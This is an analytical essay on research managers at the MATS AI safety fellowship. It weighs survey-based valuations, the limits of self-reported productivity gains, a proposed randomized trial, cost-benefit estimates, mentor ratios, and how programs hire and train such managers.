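MATS borrowed its grant question from Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who used it in a 2020 review of her business, EA Coaching. Her clients valued four sessions at an average of $6,857 when she asked how large a grant would be equally good, but at $774 when she asked what the sessions would have been worth if they were paying out of pocket. Fewer people answered the second question (22, compared with 59), but that alone can't explain a ninefold difference. People often want much more money to give something up than they would spend to get it. MATS asked only the version that produces the larger number, so its $1,000 median shows appreciation but doesn't measure what fellows would pay.

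### A few very large answers

One fellow in the summer of 2023 valued Scholar Support at $40,000. MATS checked whether this was a typo, and the fellow confirmed the figure, citing help with setting priorities, choosing a project and finding their way around the field, as well as career advice and support during difficulties.

If 30 people answered, as they seem to have done for productive hours, that single answer made up more than a third of the total. Without it, the average would have been about $2,450 instead of $3,705. Because of this answer, Scholar Support had an average more than twice that of research management, even though Scholar Support's median was lower.

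Bye's results show how unstable these averages are. Between her 2019 and 2020 reviews, the average grant equivalent rose by 351%, while the median rose by only 25%, from $800 to $1,000. The 2020 answers ranged from $80 to $100,000, and a single answer of $100,000 raises an average across 59 people by about $1,700. Bye wrote that she takes such numbers with a grain of salt because they imply more certainty than is possible.

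The large answers should still be counted. The average is the right figure for estimating what a service is worth to a whole cohort, because the total includes the people it helped most. If coaching stopped one fellow from wasting a year on the wrong career, $40,000 might be about right. But the total then depends on whether that fellow is right about what would have happened without the coaching. MATS was right to publish both figures, and anyone using the average should check how much of it comes from the top two or three answers.

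### Are 7 and 8 good scores?

A 7 or an 8 counts as neutral in a net promoter score, so by that convention the median fellow was neutral about research management, even though the average ratings of 7.9 and 7.7 look high.

A reader raised this objection to a different rating in MATS's summer 2023 results. MATS had reported that, for 94% of fellows, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the fellow continuing their research at 7 or higher out of 10. The reader suggested that this was closer to saying that 6% of fellows had failed than that 94% had succeeded. MATS replied that a 7 was a positive answer, because the scale shown to mentors labeled 5 as being on the fence and 10 as being very disappointed if the research stopped. It added that mentors gave 28% of projects a 9 and 18% a 10.

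A second objection was that people inflate their scores even on a labeled scale. One mentor then said they had given 7s and 8s to fellows they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously deserved. The first reader said this changed their mind a little.

MATS's reply defends labeled ratings well, such as the 7.3 that mentors gave to the support they received. It works less well for the question about recommending research management, which is the kind of question that net promoter scores were designed for. But the mentor's remark applies to any scale, because people mean different things by an 8 and you can't learn from a convention what a particular group meant.

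Comparing ratings by the same people avoids some of this problem. The winter fellows gave MATS as a whole an average of 9.2 and a net promoter score of +74, so they were willing to use the top of the scale, but they gave research management a score of only +23. Fellows in the summer of 2023 gave their mentors an average of 8.0 and a score of +29, almost the same as Scholar Support. They were also willing to give lower marks, since they gave the general course on alignment an average of 6.8 and a score of −18. Research management therefore scored well above the least popular part of MATS and roughly the same as the summer fellows' mentors.

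The same service can also get quite different scores in different surveys. Bye's coaching had a net promoter score of 36 in the survey she gave clients about their coaching, but 9 in an annual survey she sent to her mailing list and some former clients. A difference of a few points between Scholar Support and research management is therefore too small to show that either is better.

### Why people might be wrong about the benefit

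Fellows made all the productivity estimates by comparing what happened with their guess at what would have happened without a research manager. A newcomer on their first serious project has little idea how quickly it would have gone otherwise, and may credit ordinary progress to the manager who asked about it every week.

Liking the manager probably raises the estimates too. A fellow who has had ten friendly conversations with a manager won't enjoy writing that the manager made no difference. MATS's own staff ran the survey and wrote up the results, and most fellows applied for the extension, so they had reason to stay on good terms with the program. Even an honest fellow who is unsure whether the answer is 5% or 15% will tend to choose 15% out of gratitude.

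Fellows' reports can understate how much a manager helped. A fellow whose manager talks them out of a bad experiment never learns how many weeks it would have taken. They may also not know that something in the manager's notes prompted a useful reply from their mentor. Managers who prevent problems may therefore get less credit than those who help solve them.

Low response is less of a worry here than in most such surveys. MATS heard from 89% of its winter fellows, whereas Bye's survey of her clients drew responses from 81% of those who started in 2018 and 43% of those who started in 2020. Even if the seven fellows who did not respond gained nothing, the average gain would fall only from 21 hours to 19.

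Bye tried to check her clients' estimates by asking for their total productive hours before and after coaching. The average difference was 28 hours a month, close to the 25 that clients credited to coaching, and the medians were identical. MATS could easily do the same. But only 24 clients answered both times, and their differences ranged from a loss of 40 hours to a gain of 130. People also tend to look for a coach when work is going badly, and some would have recovered anyway.

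The reports lack a comparison group. Some winter mentors had no research manager, but their streams don't provide one, because they may have differed in other ways and only four or five of the fellows who answered had never met a manager. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* also has no group that went without research management.

Despite these weaknesses, the surveys are good evidence that most fellows and mentors wanted the service, that few felt it got in their way, and that a minority thought it had helped them a great deal. They are poor evidence for any particular percentage gain, because a true average of 5% would fit the answers about as well as 15%.

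### A better study

MATS could learn much more by randomizing when each stream gets a research manager. Half of the streams in a cohort could have one from the first week and the rest from the fourth, so every fellow would still have a manager for most of the program. At the end of week three, every fellow would write half a page on their research question, their next experiment, and the result that would make them stop. Researchers from outside MATS would rate these pages without knowing who wrote them or which group the writer was in.

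The draw should be between streams rather than individual fellows. If a manager looked after only half of a stream and persuaded the mentor to hold individual meetings, the other half would benefit too, and the study would underestimate the manager's effect. Fellows in serious difficulty during the first three weeks should still get help at once. MATS would count them with the group they were assigned to, to keep the two groups comparable.

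A three-week delay can show whether managers help fellows get started, but not whether they improve the finished research. To test that, MATS could have fellows in some streams meet their manager weekly and those in others every two weeks throughout the program, then compare their ratings from the double-blind review for the extension. If nearly all fellows apply for the extension, as MATS's figures suggest, the review would cover most of the cohort with almost no extra work.

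Other measures that MATS already collects would be less suitable. Mentors know whether their fellows have a manager, and they read the manager's notes, so their evaluations wouldn't be blind. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, the average evaluation also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even as the selection process changed. Mentors may be judging fellows against their expectations for that cohort, which would hide any general improvement. Research plan grades would be even less informative, since they barely correlated with either mentor evaluations or publications in the MATS cohorts where someone checked.

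The main difficulty is that a study would need many fellows. Some fellows produce several times as much as others, which makes a 10% improvement hard to detect. Suppose the quality of fellows' output has a standard deviation of half the average, so that about two thirds of fellows fall within 50% of the average. A study would then need about 390 fellows with a manager and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. At 300 fellows a year, MATS would need more than two and a half years to reach that number. Detecting a 5% difference between weekly and fortnightly meetings would take about 3,100 fellows in total. Randomly assigning whole streams instead of individual fellows would raise these numbers further, because fellows with the same mentor tend to have similar results.

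MATS could reduce the numbers needed a little by adjusting for what it knew about fellows when they applied. It would gain more by measuring things that research managers affect directly, such as how many days fellows continue an experiment after it stops producing anything new, or how many hours mentors spend on problems unrelated to the research. Someone who doesn't know how often fellows met their manager could estimate the days from the fellows' research logs, and mentors could record their own hours for a couple of weeks. A single cohort of 120 might be enough to show a large effect on either measure.

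Each fellow could also serve as their own comparison, with weekly meetings in one half of the program and fortnightly meetings in the other, in random order. This keeps differences between strong and weak fellows from affecting the result. The design works less well if a habit learned in the first half, such as setting weekly goals, carries over into the second.

When a reader suggested a randomized trial, Bye had no comparison group, because she took on every client she thought she could help. Paying clients also have limited patience with surveys. MATS is in a better position to run a trial. It lists research management capacity among the things that can limit a cohort, and whenever it has too few managers to serve every stream from the first day, it could draw lots to decide which streams wait.

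## Is a research manager worth the cost, and can programs find enough of them?

A research manager at MATS in Berkeley earns $130,000 to $180,000 a year, according to MATS's notice of October 2026. At $150,000, ten weeks cost about $29,000 in salary. MATS could spend that money on more fellows, so a manager is worth the cost only if the existing fellows gain more than the additional fellows would have produced.

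### Counting the extra work

In MATS's recruiting post, Daniel Filan made the simplest calculation of a research manager's value. He assumed that a manager has six fellows and that each gets 18% more done, the average of fellows' own estimates. The manager then adds about as much work as one average fellow (6 × 18% = 1.08). With the median estimate of 10% from winter 2023–24, the manager adds only 0.6 of a fellow's work.

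To compare this with a manager's salary, we need to know what a fellow costs. In autumn 2026, ten weeks of stipend came to about $11,500 and the full compute allowance to about $18,500. If housing, meals, travel and office space add another $15,000, which is a guess, a fellow costs about $45,000, and a manager's salary would pay for 0.64 of a fellow.

| Average gain per fellow | Extra work from six fellows | Cost of getting it from more fellows |
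|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.08 fellows | $48,600 |
| 14% | 0.84 fellows | $37,800 |
| 10% | 0.60 fellows | $27,000 |
| 5% | 0.30 fellows | $13,500 |

On these assumptions, the manager is the better use of money if fellows gain more than about 11% on average. Fellows reported gains close to that, but the surveys are too rough to show whether the true figure is above or below it.

The real threshold is probably lower, because an extra fellow also takes up mentor time. A manager increases the amount of research done without taking any mentor time, and may even free some. The extra fellow might also be slightly weaker than the others, though MATS described the applicants it narrowly rejected in winter 2023–24 as generally quite talented.

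Some fellows' work matters much more than others', and MATS expects most of its impact to come from its most promising applicants. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS's main job with a few exceptional researchers is to get out of their way. If he is right, research managers may be least helpful to the fellows whose work matters most.

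Suppose one of the six fellows produces half of the group's value and gains nothing from the manager, while the other five each gain 12%. The average gain is still 10%, but the manager adds only 0.36 of an average fellow's value instead of 0.6. Conversely, rescuing one brilliant but disorganized fellow might justify a manager's salary for the year.

### Counting what people say it is worth

The second calculation uses the grant equivalents from winter 2023–24, which averaged $1,711 for fellows and $5,900 for mentors. There were about three fellows per mentor that winter, so a manager with six fellows would have worked with about two mentors. At those averages, the fellows' grant equivalents add up to about $10,300 and the mentors' to $11,800. The total of about $22,000 is roughly three quarters of the $29,000 salary. With the medians of $1,000 for fellows and $3,000 for mentors, the total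 is $12,000.

A salary at the bottom of the Berkeley range doesn't change the result, since ten weeks at $130,000 a year still costs $25,000. Insurance, meals and a desk for the manager would widen the gap. At $150,000, a manager would need about eight fellows, and a proportional number of mentors, for the average valuations to cover the salary. Managers at GovAI and Pivotal Research usually have at least that many fellows, but fellows may value a manager's support less when they share it with a dozen others.

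The valuations date from March 2024 and the salaries from 2026. Raising the valuations by 10% for inflation would bring them to about $24,000, which is still too little. The service has also changed since the valuations were made.

### Why the answers differ

At the 18% average, the fellows' extra work is worth almost $49,000 under the first method, while their own share of the second total is about $10,000. Most of this difference comes from who is counted as benefiting.

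MATS asked fellows what research management was worth to them personally, and they put it at $1,711. Fellows earned $30 an hour that winter, or $12,000 for ten weeks of full-time work, so the average reported gain of 14% would be worth $1,680 at that wage, which is very close to their answer. The match may be a coincidence, because their answers about productive hours imply a much higher price per hour. But a fellow could reasonably value extra work at roughly their own pay.

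The same work is worth more to MATS than to the fellow. MATS pays for compute, housing and an office as well as the stipend, and it funds the research to benefit other people. A fellow who finishes a useful safety paper two weeks early gets only a small part of that benefit. The first method therefore better addresses the question a program or its funders should ask, but it relies on percentages that fellows could only guess at.

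This calculation also leaves out the value to mentors. If we add their $11,800 valuation to the value of the fellows' extra work, the manager breaks even when fellows gain about 6% on average. With the mentors' median valuation, the threshold is about 8%. These figures may count some benefits twice, since mentors may have valued the manager partly because the fellows got more done.

Both methods count the manager's whole salary as the cost of supporting six fellows, but at Cameron Holmes's rate, six fellows take only nine hours a week. Adding an hour for mentor meetings brings this to a quarter of the manager's time, or about $7,200 of salary over ten weeks. By this measure, research management is well worth its cost even at the lower valuation of $12,000.

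That is a fair way to count if the manager spends the rest of the week on work MATS would otherwise pay someone else to do. If not, the manager could take more fellows. MATS also has to pay managers between cohorts. However, running three cohorts a year instead of two leaves them fewer idle weeks, and fellows in the extension need them all year.

A manager with six fellows is probably worth the money to MATS, but the margin is small enough that programs should keep checking how managers spend their time. Programs with cheaper fellows should be more cautious. If a fellow costs $15,000 for ten weeks, a manager who costs $150,000 a year and supports six fellows has to raise their output by 32% to beat hiring more fellows, unless the program is limited by mentor time rather than money.

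### Have managers let mentors take more fellows?

Filan also argues that research managers help the field grow by easing the shortage of good mentorship. If a manager takes over part of a mentor's work, the mentor should be able to supervise more people. At MATS, however, the number of fellows per mentor has fallen since research management began.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
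|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (as announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The first row comes from MATS's *Winter 2023*, and the 2025 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2025*. Between the summers of 2023 and 2026, the number of fellows doubled while the number of mentors rose almost sevenfold. MATS grew by adding mentors, and there is no sign that each mentor took on more fellows.

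Part of the fall comes from how MATS counts. MATS said several mentors could share a project in the summer 2026 "megastream", which brought together mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. If three mentors share three fellows, the table shows one fellow per mentor, although each mentor may be following all three.

This can't explain the whole change. If 120 fellows were in groups of four, there would be 30 groups, each with more than three mentors, but several of the other streams that summer had only one or two mentors.

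The ratio also doesn't show the group size that most fellows experience. If two mentors have one fellow each and a third has four, there are two fellows per mentor, but most of the fellows are in a group of four. In summer 2024, the median MATS fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow. In winter 2024–25, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, counting co-mentors as one. So the typical group grew between those two cohorts, even though the longer trend in the table is downward. MATS doesn't attribute this growth to research management.

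Mentors request a number of fellows, but MATS decides how many each mentor gets. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, or about 2.6 each, when MATS expected to have only 80 places. Twelve outside advisers rated the prospective mentors, and MATS used their ratings and recommendations to decide which mentors to accept and how many fellows to give each one. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from fellows and research managers.

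With so many requests for so few places, the ratio is a poor measure of how many fellows a mentor could handle. If each of the 100 mentors in summer 2026 had wanted 2.6 fellows, they would have taken 260, more than twice the cohort. The ratio might therefore have fallen even if research managers had doubled every mentor's capacity.

MATS also has reason to spread fellows across more mentors, because it wants a varied set of research bets. In winter 2023–24, it reasoned that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. As funding for more places became available, MATS could use those places to add research topics instead of enlarging existing groups. Kidd says in an interview with Into AI Safety that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MATS more money over time because it liked how MATS chose mentors.

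Mentors have also become much easier to find. In summer 2023, MATS turned away only about two people who had expressed interest in mentoring, according to its review of that program. Two years later, 115 people applied to mentor. Kidd says that over the past few years he has given other programs the names of at least 100 people who were good enough to mentor at MATS but didn't get a place.

Research management may have helped attract mentors. A researcher who doesn't want to chase deadlines and sort out conflicts may agree to mentor if someone else will do it, and every mentor who answered in winter 2023–24 wanted to keep a research manager. But over the same period the field grew quickly, MATS became better known, and some former fellows became senior enough to mentor. The application numbers don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

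The time that managers saved mentors also suggests that we shouldn't have expected much larger groups. In winter 2023–24, the average mentor reported gaining 8.9 hours, less than half of the 20 hours that the median fellow received from a mentor over the program. Together, the mentors gained 130 hours, which would have been enough for six or seven more fellows, about a tenth of that cohort.

That is a worthwhile gain, but mentors could also use the time to give their existing fellows more attention or do their own research. For a fellow, an extra half hour with the mentor is probably better than an extra person in the group. The evidence is consistent with research managers improving supervision and making mentoring more pleasant, but it doesn't show that they have allowed each mentor to supervise more people.

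Smaller groups also affect whether a manager is worth the cost. At 1.2 fellows per mentor, a manager with six fellows would have about five mentors to keep informed instead of two. If each mentor still valued the service at $5,900, the second calculation would give almost $40,000, well above the salary. That estimate is too high, because a mentor with one fellow has less work to hand over than a mentor with three.

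### How many managers does MATS need?

MATS takes about 300 fellows a year. If the main program averages 11 weeks and three quarters of fellows stay for a six-month extension, there are about 175 fellows in the program at any time. If each research manager had six fellows, MATS would need about 30 managers. At $150,000 each, they would cost $4.5 million a year, or $15,000 for every fellow admitted. Giving each manager 12 fellows would halve both the total cost and the cost per fellow, and longer extensions would raise them.

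The salaries suggest that MATS has to compete for research managers. In its October notice, MATS offers managers in London £85,000 to £130,000, and senior managers up to £150,000 there or $200,000 in the US. MATS's December 2025 notice for senior managers listed a London maximum of £130,000, which is now the maximum for ordinary managers there. The top US salary for senior managers hasn't changed.

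Besides researchers, MATS encourages experienced team managers, coaches and engineering product managers to apply for research manager roles, as well as people already in AI safety who want to move into management. People with a strong policy background can work from Washington. According to MATS's staff profiles, one manager, Bryce, was a software engineer and productivity coach, and another, Skylar, spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. Skylar changed careers in 2025 after taking part in AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses.

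Skylar's move shows that someone from an unrelated field can prepare for the job fairly quickly. Seven years of explaining statistics to coaches may be better practice for it than another year of research. Avery Griffin, the former research manager, describes having 30 minutes to find out how someone is doing, including what they are thinking but not saying. A PhD doesn't teach this skill, and it is hard to test in an application.

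### Where research managers go next

The usual promotion is to senior research manager. People hired directly into that job in late 2025 needed at least three years of management experience and two years in a technical industry. MATS says that research managers have also gone on to lead their own teams and major projects. Filan, for example, ran mentor selection for about a year and a half.

He has since left for another job, which Kidd called "very sad." Griffin has left too. In its recruiting post, MATS quotes three other former employees, who say they learned a great deal about AI safety and enjoyed working with researchers. MATS chose them for a job advertisement, so we can't tell from their comments how most employees feel when they leave or how long they usually stay.

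The salary calculations don't account for the knowledge a program loses when a research manager leaves. One fellow in winter 2023–24 found it very useful that their manager knew how earlier fellows had experienced the program. An equally qualified replacement wouldn't have that knowledge in their first season.

Other employers want some of the same skills. Kidd says that Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling in size each year and that the nonprofit FAR AI has been doubling. He believes one manager at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them. A team in that position has good reason to hire someone who has spent two years helping AI safety researchers plan projects and settle disputes. The field may benefit when a research manager takes such a job, even though MATS has to find a replacement.

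### Are such people scarcer than researchers?

Kidd argues that the field has neglected people he calls amplifiers, who make researchers more productive by managing and supporting them. He compares them to technical program managers at software companies, who understand and coordinate engineers' work but don't do most of it themselves. Most MATS research managers fit this description.

Kidd contrasts amplifiers with two kinds of researchers. Iterators develop an existing line of research by running experiments and testing new hypotheses, while connectors turn theoretical ideas into new lines of research. His team derived the three types from interviews with 31 leaders and hiring managers at AI safety organizations and published the results in 2024.

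According to Kidd, organizations with 10 to 30 full-time staff wanted amplifiers more than any other type of hire. This makes sense, because 25 researchers can't coordinate informally the way five usually can. Larger organizations wanted amplifiers almost as much as iterators. Overall, though, iterators were in the greatest demand.

The interviews don't show that the field as a whole needs more managers than researchers. There were only 31 interviews, and only some can have been with organizations of 10 to 30 staff. They also covered many jobs besides research management. A safety company looking for someone to run a team of 20 may not need a person whose experience is in coaching newcomers for three months.

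Scarcity depends on the number of candidates as well as the number of jobs. Kidd's stronger argument is that suitable candidates are hard to find, because an organization needs someone who is both a good people manager and experienced in research. Relatively few former MATS fellows have taken such jobs, and Kidd thinks there is no good training program for the role.

Kidd thinks status also plays a part. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more credit than founders and people who build programs, and that this drives potential amplifiers away. Members of his staff have told him that when they said they worked in operations, people's faces fell. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he builds programs himself, and says that many of his claims have less support than he would like.

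He expects amplifiers to become the most wanted type within a year or two, because AI systems will take over more technical work and leave people to manage researchers and teams of AI agents. John Teichman's later interviews for MATS only partly support this. They showed growing demand for amplifiers in late 2025, especially in governance. But technical organizations still mostly wanted iterators, and a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI handled more routine experiments.

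A research manager can take some work off senior supervisors, whom Teichman found to be scarce, but usually can't replace them. When asked about the forecasts from 2024, Teichman said that MATS hadn't formally checked whether they had held up, and that the forecasts seemed right in direction but subject to change.

The scarcity of research managers depends partly on what programs ask of them. If every manager must be able to find flaws in an experiment, programs have to hire from the same small group as research teams, but if mentors supply the technical judgment, programs can also hire teachers, coaches and product managers. Kidd says Google partly separates research management from people management, and that MATS tries to do the same with mentors and research managers. This split makes hiring easier but works badly for fellows whose mentors are rarely available.

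Programs could also train more managers. In autumn 2026, MATS ran its first track for founders and people who build AI safety programs. Some of its fellows may become good managers, though founding an organization is a different job from looking after other people's projects. Kidd suggests that training for amplifiers would have to be very different from a research fellowship, because amplifiers succeed by making other people better at their work.

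### Managing for one season

Some researchers could help ease the shortage of research managers by taking the job on a contract of about three months. This would suit someone who has finished some research but hasn't yet found a permanent job. Each manager might look after five groups, made up of a mentor and three or four fellows each.

In one season, a research manager would see how five mentors supervise and how five projects succeed or fail. A fellow would need more than a year to work on that many projects. The manager would also practice setting priorities, dividing up work and keeping a team going, skills they would need to lead a group of their own.

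The main drawback for researchers who become research managers is that their own research slows down or stops. A half-finished project can become outdated in three months, or another group can publish the same result. Managing 15 to 20 people can also be emotionally tiring, especially for someone who has never had to tell a fellow that a project isn't working.

Working as a research manager has a mixed effect on job prospects. Organizations told Teichman that they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from someone they trust. A manager gets to know five mentors, who mostly see how well the manager organizes other people's research, while a fellow works with only one mentor, who can vouch for the fellow's own research and may hire them. Someone without a first-author paper would usually do better to write one before managing, but someone who already has two or three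 could gain more from a season of managing than from another paper.

By hiring research managers on contract, programs would get people who know current methods and could bring in more of them for a large cohort. But a contract manager would leave just as most fellows began their extension, when they see less of their mentors. Managing five groups of three or four fellows would also take 22 to 30 hours a week at Holmes's rate, not counting meetings with mentors. Contractors would work best under a senior manager who stays between cohorts, and with a week or two of overlap to hand over their fellows.
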